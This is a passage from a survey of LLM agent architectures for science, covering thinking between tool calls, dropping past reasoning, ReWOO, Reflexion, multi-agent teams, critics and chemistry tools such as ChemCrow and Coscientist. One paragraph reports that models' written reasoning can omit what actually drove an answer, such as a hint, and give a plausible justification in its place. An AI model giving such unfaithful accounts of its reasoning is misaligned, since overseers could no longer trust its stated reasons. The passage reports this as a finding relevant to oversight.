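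The experiments show that prompting with exemplars was fragile, and that success on tasks resembling the exemplars is poor evidence of reasoning. They covered only one household game and four models, so they can't show that written reasoning is useless to agents. Anyone who still builds a scientific agent by prompting with exemplars should test it on kinds of task that the exemplars leave out, since an agent whose examples all involve precipitates might fail at a flame test.

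### Thinking between tool calls in newer models

Many newer models learn to write ReAct's dense thoughts in training, without exemplars. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report on models from the Chinese company MiniMax, calls this pattern "interleaved thinking".

Some models that can reason don't interleave reasoning with tool use on their own. In an experiment described in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), Qwen3 reasoning models had a Python tool available in 400 attempts at mathematics problems, but they almost never called it and kept reasoning in text.

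When models use tools, thinking between calls usually helps. Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, a "think" tool that only lets the model write down a thought, much like the thoughts in ReAct's formal definition. On a simulated customer-service test, the success rate rose from 78.3% to 81.2% for retail requests. It rose from 37.0% to 57.0% for airline requests, but there the model also had a prompt with examples of useful reasoning, so the tool may not account for the whole gain.

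*Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) reports the reverse experiment, removing the think tool, on 400 puzzles that require finding the rule behind a pattern of coloured squares. The success rate fell from 57.5% to 51.75% (95% confidence interval for the loss, 2.5 to 9 points), and the cost fell by 32%, from 25 to 17 cents a puzzle. The experiment can't separate the benefit of writing more tokens from the benefit of having a private place to write them.

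Thinking can also make an agent worse. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) tested models that control a body in a simulated or physical space. Turning on thinking improved Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 at perception and planning but reduced their success at precise actions such as alignment and navigation. A laboratory agent might therefore work better if it thinks about which sample to move next and leaves the positioning of the robot arm to ordinary control software.

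*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) gives examples of three other ways that thinking backfired. In one, the model worked through a calculation in its thoughts, reached a confident wrong answer and never ran the code tool, which it used correctly when thinking was off. In another, it concluded that an online document was inaccessible and stopped without searching. In the third, a strong prior belief led it to search for confirmation of a guess, whereas the same model without thinking sent a neutral query and found the answer.

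These are selected cases, so they don't show how often such failures happen. The biased search is probably the most worrying for science, because its results can look like independent support. The cation run contains a mild version of it, in which the agent looked up only lead when three candidates were left.

### Keeping or dropping earlier thoughts

MiniMax (2025) tested its M2 model with earlier thoughts kept in the context and with them deleted.

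| Test | What the agent does | Score with thoughts kept | Score with thoughts dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau² | Customer service with tools | 87 | 64 |
| BrowseComp | Finds obscure facts online | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| GAIA | Answers questions using various tools | 75.7 | 67.9 |
| xBench | Web research | 72.0 | 66.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes bugs in real software | 69.4 | 67.2 |

Some of the differences are large, but MiniMax designed the model to work with its earlier thoughts in view, so part of the loss could come from putting it in an unfamiliar situation. Keeping earlier thoughts also helped other models. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports a benefit of about 2 to 5% for Qwen3 reasoning models on a test of tool calls over several turns. In *DeepTool* (2026), keeping the thoughts helped on all seven benchmarks.

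Software agents seem to need their old thoughts much less. In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026) ran two coding agents on 100 bugs with the same base model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The agents fixed an average of 72.6 and 74.6 bugs with nothing deleted. They fixed 74 and 72 when the program deleted all reasoning more than two turns old.

Deleting each thought before the next turn didn't reduce the number of fixes either, but it made the typical run 105% longer for one agent and 35% longer for the other. Observations were far more important. When the program deleted all tool output before the model could read it, one agent fixed 14 bugs and the other fixed none.

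With caching, removing all the older reasoning also raised the estimated cost by 44% and 22%. The models wrote more new reasoning to make up for what was missing.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* that deleting all past thinking raised the average score on 80 office, coding, web and security tasks from 62.7 to 71.8. Most of the gain came from the security tasks, where the score rose by 23 points, while the coding score hardly changed. The average probably deserves little weight, because the scores shifted a lot between sets of tasks. When they deleted only the more predictable parts of the reasoning, the score on web tasks fell by 9 points in a set of 40 tasks, rose by 19.5 in the set of 80 and fell by 2.2 in the full set of 260.

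Their controlled tests are more informative. They stopped agents partway through a task, changed what was in the context and scored what the agent did next:

- With the full history, the score was 0.872.
- With only the latest reasoning kept, it was the same.
- With only the latest reasoning deleted, it fell to 0.760.
- With all the reasoning deleted, it fell to 0.675.

But once an agent had saved the relevant code to disk, clearing the later reasoning made no difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that a thought matters most while it is the only reliable record of a conclusion.

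This could explain why the results vary so much by task. A coding agent's conclusions soon end up in files that it can read again. A customer-service agent may work out which refund rule applies to a passenger and record that only in a thought. MiniMax's scores fit this explanation, with a gap of 2 points for software and 23 for customer service, but the comparison wasn't designed to test it.

Keeping every thought isn't always best, though. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) covers conversations without tools, such as bargaining, offering emotional support and persuading someone to donate to charity. Keeping earlier reasoning improved the average result in bargaining but lowered the other three outcomes.

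For a laboratory agent, it makes sense to keep the thoughts by default and have the agent write its conclusions in a notebook file before the program deletes anything. In the cation run, the reason for ruling out silver and mercury appears only in the fourth thought. Without that thought, the trajectory records that a precipitate dissolved on heating, but not why this indicated lead.

### Paying for more thinking

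*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether more thinking between actions helps further, using work much closer to science than customer service or household games. The benchmark has eight machine-learning research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model under test designs experiments, describes them in words and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, which is the same for every attempt, runs the experiments. Each attempt has a budget of 40 hours on one high-end graphics processor (GPU).

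Most of the models run in a simple ReAct scaffold with a command line, web search, a page reader and a command for waiting until an experiment finishes. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts and took the best attempt on each problem as the standard. They then calculated a compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = GPU time the expert needed to reach a score ÷ GPU time the model needed to reach it

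A model with a multiplier of 2 reaches the expert's score in half the time. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A strong model can therefore outperform experts at this kind of experimental design with only a basic ReAct loop.

To measure the effect of thinking, Jaffe and Sherburn ran an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, on six of the problems at low, medium and maximum reasoning effort. The multiplier rose with each increase in effort. They then built a variant called ReAct-Super-Think, which makes the model keep working during an experiment until it has produced 200,000 tokens or the experiment has finished.

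The model used the time sensibly, reading more widely, often writing down numerical predictions before the results arrived, and listing conditions for stopping an experiment early. Its multiplier was 1.38 times the one at maximum effort in the ordinary scaffold, but the confidence interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so forced thinking may have had no benefit, or even done slight harm. Forced thinking also raised the total cost by 53%.

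Taken at face value, 1.38 means the same score takes about 28% less GPU time. At the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume, that saves roughly $28 on a $100 attempt, which wouldn't pay for much extra thinking. Extra thinking could be much more worthwhile for an experiment that takes three weeks or uses up a rare sample.

More thinking also doesn't guarantee good experimental habits. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much results varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the newest models in the comparison, rarely repeated an experiment to check for random variation.

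The problems were also easier than most science in that every submission quickly received a reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores on four problems, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. The same agent would probably be less useful to a chemist whose measurements are slow and noisy.

### Whether the thoughts explain the actions

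Yao and colleagues also favored written thoughts because people can read them to see why an agent acts and edit them to correct it. They showed a person redirecting a run by changing its thoughts, but left systematic tests to later work. Editing can work because the model reads the changed text before its next action, but the original text may not have contained everything behind the earlier actions. Researchers have found that a model's written reasoning can leave out something that changed its answer, such as a hint in the question, and offer a plausible justification instead. Thoughts also don't always lead to workable actions. In the ALFWorld tests by Verma and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Instruct followed 40% of its thoughts with an invalid command. A chemist can still use the thoughts to find where a run went wrong, or to catch an openly stated mistake before the next step. But a reassuring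 thought is weak evidence that an action is safe or correct, so any check that matters should examine the action itself and the instrument readings that follow.

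## Choosing when to plan and how many agents to use

A ReAct agent chooses one step at a time. The loop doesn't require it to commit to a plan or get a second opinion before it declares the task finished, so it can repeat itself, lose track of the goal or stop too soon.

In *ReWOO*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) read 100 of ReAct's failed attempts at HotpotQA questions and saw the first two problems. The agent often tried one tool, switched to another when that failed, then went back to the first, and kept alternating until it ran out of context. In runs of more than four steps, it sometimes strayed from the question. The model was GPT-3.5, which could read only 4,096 tokens, so a current model would take much longer to run out of context.

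Newer models still stop too soon. *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (2026) describes a test in which a standard agent had exactly the tools each task required. In 15 of its 18 failures, the agent gave up because it concluded that no available tool could complete the task.

Builders have responded by changing when the agent plans, or by splitting its work among several agents.

### Planning everything first

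ReWOO, short for "reasoning without observation", moves all the planning to the start. A planner writes the whole list of steps, with a placeholder such as #E1 for each result it doesn't have yet. A worker then runs the tools and fills in the placeholders. Finally, a solver reads the plan and the results and writes the answer. For the unknown metal ion, a plan might look like this:

```
Plan: See whether the metal forms an insoluble chloride.
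#E1 = test[add dilute HCl]
Plan: Find out which insoluble chlorides dissolve in hot water.
#E2 = search[solubility of metal chlorides in hot water]
Plan: Check whether this one does.
#E3 = test[warm the precipitate from #E1 in water]
```

If the acid produces no precipitate, the last step has nothing to warm, and the planner never gets a chance to reconsider.

Xu and colleagues compared ReWOO with ReAct on six public sets of questions, using the same tools and example questions for both. ReWOO was more accurate on all six, by an average of 2.6 percentage points, and used 64% fewer tokens. The largest gain, 7.2 points, was on trivia questions, but the model answered those even more accurately without tools. On 53 high-school physics questions, the set closest to science, ReWOO got one more right than ReAct.

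ReWOO's token savings over ReAct are smaller now that providers offer caching. For a ten-step run with a 2,000-token prompt, ReWOO's planner and solver would together process about 9,000 tokens, while ReAct with caching would use the equivalent of 10,100. At fifty steps ReWOO would still cost less than a third as much, but few scientific tasks can be planned that far in advance.

Xu and colleagues also made every tool return "No evidence found." ReAct's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 40.8% to zero, while ReWOO's fell from 42.4% to 13.2%. They count ReWOO's smaller drop as robustness, but it would be a doubtful advantage in a laboratory, because the remaining correct answers can't have come from the tools. A chemist whose instruments have all failed would probably prefer an error message to an identification from the model's memory.

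The ReWOO paper acknowledges that planning ahead fails when the agent knows little about its surroundings. In a household game, an agent that has to put a vase in a safe doesn't know where the vase is, so its plan would have to cover every drawer, shelf and cabinet. An agent analyzing an unknown sample faces the same difficulty. ReWOO is a better fit for tasks where the steps are known in advance, even if the results are not, such as looking up the same five properties for each solvent on a list.

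### Retrying after a failed run

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) adds a second loop around the ReAct loop. The agent attempts the task, and an evaluator judges the attempt. If the attempt fails, a model reads the trajectory and writes a short note on what went wrong. The program then restarts the task with at most the last three notes in the context.

In one household game, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picked up the mug from desk 1, where the lamp was, but then went to desk 2 and tried to use a lamp that wasn't there. The note included the lamp's location and advice to find it first, and the agent succeeded within a few steps on its second attempt.

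For these games the evaluator could be a simple rule that failed an attempt if the same action got the same response more than three times or the agent took more than 30 actions. With up to 12 attempts at each game, the agent completed 130 of 134. An agent that restarted without notes stopped improving after six or seven attempts. But in the mock online shop the notes didn't help, and Shinn and colleagues ended the experiment after four attempts with no sign of improvement.

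Reflexion depends heavily on the evaluator. On 50 hard programming problems, GPT-4 gave these results:

| Method | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 60 |
| Retries with tests but no reflection | 60 |
| Retries with reflection but no tests | 52 |
| Retries with both | 68 |

Without tests, the model couldn't tell when its program was already correct, and it made changes that broke working code. Bad tests also caused trouble on another set of problems, where 16% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong and Reflexion did slightly worse than a single attempt. On HotpotQA, the agent learned after each attempt whether its answer matched the official one, feedback that nobody can give for an unknown sample.

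Every attempt also began with a fresh copy of the game. A data analysis or a simulation can start again in the same way, but a synthesis often can't.

Reflexion is still in use. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) describes a version for puzzles in simulated physics, in which a separate model has to cite exact coordinates or collisions when it explains a failure. If that model returns nothing, the agent tries again without an explanation. Anyone testing reflection needs this kind of retry as a comparison, because some retries succeed by luck. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) trains the model itself to reflect. It corrupts tool results in 557 practice environments and trains on examples of recovery that an automatic checker has confirmed.

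### Searching over several branches

Reflexion goes back to the start of a task, whereas branch search can return to any earlier point. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) had a model propose several next thoughts, rate them, continue from the best ones and drop the unpromising ones. On 100 puzzles that required combining four numbers to make 24, GPT-4 solved 74% this way and 4% with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. Returning to an earlier thought was easy because a thought changes nothing outside the context.

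When branches include tool calls, the program has to keep each branch's effects separate. BRIA, the system in *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively*, tries tools in separate branches and carries selected results into the main run. In one test it chose from about 53 tools, only 13 of which the task needed, and succeeded 88% of the time. It outperformed the standard agent, which had only the needed tools but gave up early.

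Each branch that an agent tests in the laboratory needs its own portion of the sample. Trying three options at each of three steps takes 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 tests, which would exhaust most samples. A scientific agent should therefore do most of its branching in simulation or on paper, and test only the most promising branch in the laboratory.

### Following a fixed workflow

A state machine is a set of stages with fixed rules for moving between them. The language model does the work within a stage but can't skip ahead or invent a new stage.

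Qu, Huang and colleagues (2025) used this design in *CRISPR-GPT for agentic automation of gene-editing experiments*. CRISPR changes DNA at a chosen place. A CRISPR experiment involves a familiar series of decisions, such as which editing enzyme to use, how to direct it to the gene and how to get it into the cells. The system divides this work into 22 tasks, each with its own state machine, and experts have arranged the tasks into sequences for common experiments. A user can follow one of these sequences or have a planner model assemble one to fit a written request.

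Researchers with little gene-editing experience used CRISPR-GPT to switch off four genes in human lung cancer cells and activate two in melanoma cells. These experiments show that the workflow can succeed in the laboratory, but they don't show that it works better than a freer agent. BioProAgent applies a state machine to laboratory equipment, mainly for safety.

Fixed stages seem to work less well than flexible loops for open questions. *HeurekaBench* (Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić, 2026) tested three agents on questions from published single-cell studies, which measure molecules such as RNA in individual cells. CellVoyager plans, codes, handles feedback, interprets and summarises in a fixed order. It scored 2.03 out of 5 on the open questions, against 2.31 for Biomni and 2.34 for BixBench-Agent, which have more flexible loops. On multiple-choice questions, it got 28% right, against 50%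 for Biomni and 44% for BixBench-Agent.

All three agents used the same base model. CellVoyager had trouble repairing its code, and the number of steps had to be set in advance, so it sometimes ran out of steps before reaching an answer. But the comparison covered only 40 questions, and Panigrahi and colleagues had removed the stage in which CellVoyager proposes hypotheses, which is part of its intended function.

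### Dividing the work among agents

ChatInvent, which chemists at AstraZeneca use to design molecules and plan their synthesis, began as a single agent with all the tools. He, Lai and colleagues (2026) report in *Democratising real-world drug discovery through agentic AI* that they first tried LangChain's ReAct agent, but it often sent arguments to tools in the wrong format. They had more success with LangChain's Structured Chat agent, so the difficulty was with the text format rather than ReAct's loop of reasoning and tool use.

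As the developers added tools, the single agent's context had to hold more and more instructions. They replaced the agent with a supervisor that splits each request and sends the parts to specialists in molecular design, synthesis, format conversion and data analysis. Each specialist normally reads only its own part. In testing, specialists that read the whole request sometimes replied that they couldn't answer, even when part of it was in their specialty.

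The handovers introduced new errors. The supervisor sometimes cut off long SMILES strings when passing them on, and a shortened string can describe a different but valid molecule. Some specialists now receive the user's original text for this reason.

He and colleagues compared the two designs on 33 typical requests, with three attempts at each and stand-in tools that returned prepared results. The new design, a team of agents, was faster, used fewer tokens and more often made the complete sequence of tool calls. But it was not clearly more reliable, because it also made more faulty tool calls, most of which it corrected, and a slightly larger share of its sequences were wrong.

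*Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that divides the work of coming up with hypotheses among several agents. Some propose hypotheses, others criticise or improve them, and a ranking agent compares them in pairs, often through a simulated debate. Each hypothesis gets a rating like a chess player's, and agents work further on the higher-rated ones.

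The system suggested existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, and some of them inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. It also proposed a mechanism by which certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, which researchers had already found but not yet published. These results are impressive, but they don't show how much the division into roles contributed. A single agent with the same computing budget might have found some of the same ideas.

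Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, keeps long investigations coherent by having its agents share a structured summary. The agents analyse data and read papers in parallel for up to 12 hours, adding what they learn to the summary, which guides the next round. According to *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), the agents read about 1,500 papers and execute 42,000 lines of code in an average run. Scientists who checked statements from the system's reports found 79% accurate overall, but only 58% of those that interpreted or combined findings.

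A shared record can also help agents avoid ideas that have already failed. In *week 267*, the newsletter writer doctorpenguin describes AutoScientists, a team of agents that keeps a list of failed ideas. In about 100 attempts to improve the training of a small language model, the team found seven improvements, while a single agent found none. The comparison is based on one run, and the single agent might have done better with the same list.

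A team built from the best components isn't always the best team. In *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), teams of agents generally outperformed single agents at medical diagnosis. But a team that used the strongest component for each job was right only 67.7% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the top team. A builder who replaces one specialist in a system like ChatInvent therefore needs to retest the whole system.

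### Fifty single-cell analyses

In *Benchmarking LLM-based agents for single-cell omics analysis*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared three arrangements, using eight models and 50 data-analysis tasks. In the ReAct version, one agent did everything. In the AutoGen version, a manager agent chose which specialist acted next and when to stop. In the LangGraph version, fixed rules determined both. The researchers chose to use fixed rules there, since LangGraph can also run an ordinary ReAct loop.

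ReAct with Grok 3 beta scored highest overall of any combination. But ReAct failed completely with DeepSeek-V3, because the model didn't call its tools correctly and the agent wrongly treated the task as finished. Any loop that ends when the model stops requesting tools has the same risk. Requiring an explicit finish action, as the original ReAct did, would at least make this failure visible.

ReAct also took two to three times as many rounds of interaction and correction as the other two arrangements, but it retrieved relevant knowledge 12 to 18% more accurately.

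Liu and colleagues then tested the ReAct and AutoGen systems with parts removed, running both on Grok 3 beta. Without the requirement to plan first, AutoGen did worse and ReAct did better, though both needed many more rounds. Removing AutoGen's rules about which agent could act next didn't change its success rate. Removing self-correction hurt performance the most, but in that test the program ended the run at the first coding error, so the result shows the value of debugging and has little bearing on written reflections like those in Reflexion.

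Good plans did not reliably lead to good results. AutoGen with DeepSeek-R1 wrote plans that scored as well as those of the best models, but its success rate was 66% lower. Code quality predicted task success much better than plan quality did. In *Can AI agents actually do bioinformatics?*, the blogger acribbs similarly considers workflow planning largely solved, but not the interpretation of results.

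The models date from early 2025 or earlier, and even the best combination scored only about 0.4 out of 1 for agreement with the reference analyses. Current models would probably do better in all three arrangements, and the ranking could change.

### Newer models on general questions

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds. GAIA's questions require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The scaffolds were a ReAct loop; a team with a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress; and a two-stage design in which the model writes a plan and then carries it out in a fresh context. Unlike in ReWOO, the model could still react to results during the second stage. Each model had three attempts at 53 easier and 86 harder questions.

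The choice of scaffold mattered most for Claude Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, it got 84% right in the three-role team and 56% with ReAct. This 28-point gap excludes runs that failed because of a fault in Anthropic's interface, which mainly affected the two planned scaffolds. Counting those runs as wrong reduces the gap to 14 points. The true difference may lie in between, since the fault arose while fetching web pages and the excluded runs may have involved harder questions. The team's advantage over ReAct was 6 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2 points for GPT-5.5, both small enough to be due to chance.

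Averaged over the five models, the scaffolds also behaved differently on the harder questions:

| Measure | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per attempt | 22.0 | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| Working time (seconds) | 151 | 115 | 93 |
| Attempts with a tool error that still succeeded (%) | 38 | 57 | 51 |

These figures don't isolate the effect of planning, because ReAct also had a web browser where the others had a search tool, and it had no text editor. Starace also turned off the models' built-in reasoning, so a separate planning stage may have helped partly by making up for its absence.

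The two planned scaffolds had identical tools, so the comparison between them is cleaner. On the harder questions, Gemini answered 86% correctly with the two-stage design, at $0.23 per correct answer, and 75% with the three-role team, at $0.41. Adding a third role therefore raised Gemini's cost without improving its accuracy. But the two-stage design worked badly for Claude Haiku 4.5, which got only 23% of the easier questions right with it, 23 percentage points less than with its best scaffold.

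Scaffolds made almost no difference in the record-sorting test by Ou and colleagues, so their effect evidently depends on the task, the tools and the model. A builder can't safely assume that a result from one combination will hold for another.

### Where to put a critic

A critic is a model that reviews the agent's work. It can review each action, the plan or the final answer.

*DeReAct* splits the ReAct loop into three roles. The "Brain" proposes actions, as in ReAct. A critic checks each action before it runs and can block it. A context manager then updates a short record of what the tools have shown, leaving out the Brain's unconfirmed reasoning. It accepts the final answer only if this record supports it. The table gives the change in success rate relative to ReAct on 165 GAIA questions and 489 software bugs.

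| Model in the Brain role | GAIA (points) | Software bugs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | +6.5 | +7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +4.2 | +5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +1.0 | −0.3 |

The weakest model gained the most, and the changes for Opus were within the range of chance. The extra roles did make Opus more careful on GAIA. The share of runs with complete evidence rose from 61% to 70%, and the share with an acknowledged guess fell from 21% to 15%. For a scientist who will rely on the answer, that could justify the extra roles even with no gain in accuracy.

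However, the average GAIA run with Opus cost $4.85, compared with $1.70 for ReAct, before any savings from caching. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced the second Opus as the reviewer managing the context, accuracy on GAIA fell 5 points below ReAct's.

Panigrahi and colleagues tested where to place a critic in the Biomni agent. The agent answered 50 open questions about single-cell data with no critic, with a critic that reviewed its first plan, and with a critic that reviewed its analysis when the agent was ready to stop. GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 5, usually within a point of human experts' grades.

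| Base model | No critic | Critic after the plan | Critic at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.08 | 1.92 | 2.40 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 1.85 | 1.56 | 1.73 |

Criticising the plan hurt both GPT-OSS and Qwen3. At that stage the critic has no results to examine, and it may push the agent away from a workable approach. A critic at the end helped GPT-OSS but slightly hurt Qwen3.

Panigrahi and colleagues add that the final critic mostly improved answers that had scored badly without it and, with Qwen3, worsened good ones. Some of that pattern would appear in any repeat of the experiment, since unusually bad answers tend to score higher on a second try and unusually good ones lower. The averages in the table, each from three runs, are more trustworthy.

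*Evaluating System Design Choices in Biomedical AI Agents*, a smaller test of Biomni, also supports using a critic at the end. The best of its six settings used GPT-4.1, a tool retriever and a final critic, and answered 60% of 50 questions correctly.

### Matching the arrangement to the task

A plain loop suits work in which each result determines the next step, such as identifying an unknown ion. It also suits problems with a quick and reliable score, where the agent can keep trying. In *Simple Agents Outperform Experts in Biomedical Imaging Workflow Optimization*, Wang, Horstmann and colleagues had simple agents adapt image-analysis software to new data. For detecting spots in microscope images, the agent's version scored 0.929 out of 1 for accuracy, and the experts' version 0.841.

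A fixed workflow makes sense when experts agree on the steps and missing one would cause serious problems, as in a standard gene-editing experiment. The agent can still run a small loop within a stage, for example to search for a better guide sequence. If the question is open, fixed stages are more likely to hinder the work.

Long computational projects fall between these cases, and separating planning from execution seems to help there. AblateCell reruns published models of how cells respond to changes, then removes parts of each model to find which matter. *AblateCell* (2026) reports that merging its planner and executor into one agent cut the success rate from 88.9% to 65.4% and raised the cost from $6.30 to $9.80. The test covered only three models' code, but the difference is large.

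Using several agents is easiest to justify when one context can't hold all the instructions, as at AstraZeneca, or when a project needs many different ideas and someone can test the best of them. For most other work, it is reasonable to start with a plain loop, study its failures, and add only what addresses the most common one. An agent that stops too soon needs a check on its final answer, and one that repeats itself needs a record of what it has tried. Any addition should then be compared with a plain loop that has the same tools and budget and retries as often as the budget allows.

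## Giving the agent a field's tools and knowledge

None of these arrangements gives an agent tools or knowledge specific to chemistry or biology. A plain loop, a planner or a team of specialists would run the same way on a task outside science, such as booking a hotel.

### Where field knowledge can come from

ReAct's formal definition doesn't restrict what the actions do. Yao and colleagues considered this a strength, because they could move from encyclopedia questions to a simulated online shop by changing the actions and the examples in the prompt. But it also means that knowledge of a field has to come from outside the loop, through the model's weights, its prompt or its tools.

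In the original experiments, all three were general. The examples for question answering and fact-checking were a few randomly chosen cases, and adding more didn't improve the results, which suggests they mainly taught the model a format. The only outside source was Wikipedia.

In the cation run, the idea of starting with hydrochloric acid came from the model's weights, and the figure for lead chloride's solubility came from the search tool. Without either, the loop would still run, but the tests would probably be useless.

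Language models often make mistakes when writing molecular structures. The SMILES string CCc1ccc(Cl)cc1 describes a benzene ring carrying an ethyl group and a chlorine atom. If a model writing from memory drops one "c" from the ring, five carbons remain. Each must form a double bond with another carbon in the ring, which is impossible with an odd number. Chemistry software such as RDKit would reject the string. A plain ReAct agent has no such software, so the invalid structure enters the context as part of a thought, and the model can treat it as fact in later steps.

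In a 2023 preprint, *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, Bran, Cox and colleagues asked GPT-4, without tools, how to make Takemoto's catalyst, a known compound with two nitrogen atoms attached to a ring of carbons. GPT-4 proposed six steps from a starting material with one nitrogen and one oxygen on the ring, but no step replaced the oxygen. It also gave the first product a name that described a ring containing silicon, although the reaction would only attach a silicon group to the outside of the existing ring. A chemist would notice these errors, but the answer is fluent and uses the right vocabulary. *From intuition to AI*, a review of how drug researchers represent molecules, also warns that language models often invent structures and systematic names.

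### Building tools by hand

Bran and colleagues built ChemCrow to reduce such errors. It gives 18 tools to GPT-4 through a ReAct-format prompt that lists each tool's name, purpose and expected input. Some tools are general, such as web search and a Python interpreter. Others find a molecule's structure or price, predict a reaction's product or plan a synthesis, and three check for hazards.

One tool turns a compound's name into a SMILES string, so GPT-4 no longer has to write the structure from memory. The tool searches a supplier's database, then the public database PubChem, and finally tries a program that translates systematic names by rule.

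When a user asked ChemCrow to synthesize an insect repellent, it chose DEET, planned the reaction and ran it on RoboRXN, an IBM robotic platform that users control over the internet. It did the same for three known organocatalysts, small organic molecules that speed up reactions. It proposed a single step for one of them, Takemoto's catalyst. All four syntheses gave the expected compound.

The RoboRXN platform sometimes rejects a procedure, for example because it uses too little solvent. ChemCrow corrected such procedures without human help, but it did so in a separate loop inside the execution tool, where a language model read the platform's errors and adjusted the steps. The main ReAct loop called this tool as a single action, so much of the skill was in the tool.

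In the journal version of the paper, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that someone using the tools one by one would probably get the same result. The syntheses are good evidence that the tools worked and that GPT-4 could use them in a sensible order, but weaker evidence of chemical insight, especially because all four compounds were already known.

ChemCrow also helped find a new chromophore, a molecule that absorbs light at particular wavelengths. Following a user's instructions, it cleaned a dataset, trained a statistical model on it and suggested a molecule that should absorb most strongly at 369 nanometres. The team made the molecule and measured its peak at 336 nanometres. Bran and colleagues describe this as approximately the desired property, though it is 33 nanometres off. One molecule is not enough to tell how often such suggestions would come this close.

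Four expert chemists graded ChemCrow and plain GPT-4 on 14 tasks. They saw the answers in random order, and the team had rewritten ChemCrow's in an ordinary style to hide their source. The experts strongly preferred ChemCrow overall. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* reports that they gave it 9.24 out of 10 for accuracy, against 4.79 for GPT-4. Plain GPT-4 did better only on easy tasks, such as making paracetamol, where it could rely on what it had memorised.

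A second copy of GPT-4, used as a grader, instead scored plain GPT-4 higher. It gave the higher mark to the flawed route to Takemoto's catalyst, commenting that it "demonstrates a deep understanding of organic synthesis". The grader had no tools either, so it couldn't check the chemistry and apparently rewarded fluency. Anyone who adds tools to an agent and grades the result with a model without tools could wrongly conclude that the tools made the agent worse.

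### Searching a robot's documentation

Coscientist, described by Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023) in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, relies more on supplied text. Its main module, also GPT-4, has only four commands: search the web, run Python, search documentation and perform an experiment. It runs much the same loop as ReAct, but Boiko and colleagues mention ReAct only as a possible improvement.

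The documentation search turns each section of a manual into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same to the model's query, then returns the sections whose numbers are closest to the query's. This lets a model use equipment that didn't exist when the model was trained.

Boiko and colleagues tested this with a heating and shaking module for the Opentrons OT-2, a robot that moves liquids between small wells. The module came out after GPT-4's training cutoff. Coscientist had to carry out the Suzuki and Sonogashira couplings, two standard reactions that use palladium to join carbon fragments. It searched the web for conditions, calculated the volumes and wrote a program for the robot, but got the name of one of the module's functions wrong. It then consulted the manual and corrected the program, which ran successfully. Analysis of the mixtures showed that each reaction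 had made its expected product. People moved the plates by hand but made none of the decisions.

GPT-4 did not know the programming language used by Emerald Cloud Lab, a laboratory that customers operate remotely, but the same approach worked. With the relevant pages of the manual in its context, Coscientist wrote valid code to analyse a caffeine sample. The code ran, but the instrument injected an air bubble along with the sample. The manual supplied the right command, but nothing in the manual or the command revealed the bad measurement.

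Web search helped less consistently. Tested on seven compounds, GPT-4 with web search got full marks for its syntheses of four, including aspirin, and was the only system to give an acceptable synthesis of ibuprofen. For two very common compounds, ethyl acetate and benzoic acid, it did worse than some models without search. About half of the pages it retrieved when planning the palladium reactions came from Wikipedia.

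### Finding tools in the literature

ChemCrow and Coscientist cover what their developers thought to include. In *Biomni*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used published research to decide what their agent should include. They took the 100 most recent papers in each of 25 subject categories on bioRxiv, where biologists post papers before journals review them. They then used a language model to list the tasks, software and databases needed to repeat the work in each paper.

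People still did much of the selection. *Biomni* reports that the team narrowed the results to about 1,900 recurring tasks, then removed duplicates and anything a few lines of code could do. Scientists built the remaining tools with the help of coding agents, and each tool had to pass a test case. The final collection had 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. The team acknowledges that choosing recent papers may have left out older methods that are still useful.

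Biomni puts only part of this into its context. A separate model first selects the tools, data and software that seem relevant to the request. Biomni then writes a plan, acts by running code, and revises the plan as results come in.

Huang and colleagues tested Biomni on LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology research. On questions that require looking things up in databases, Biomni got 74.4% right, compared with 74.7% for human experts and 40.8% for a ReAct agent that could run code. On questions about DNA and protein sequences, Biomni got 81.9% and the experts 78.8%. The test used only an eighth of the benchmark, and the team had refined Biomni's database tools on 45 similar questions, so some of its advantage may not carry over to other work.

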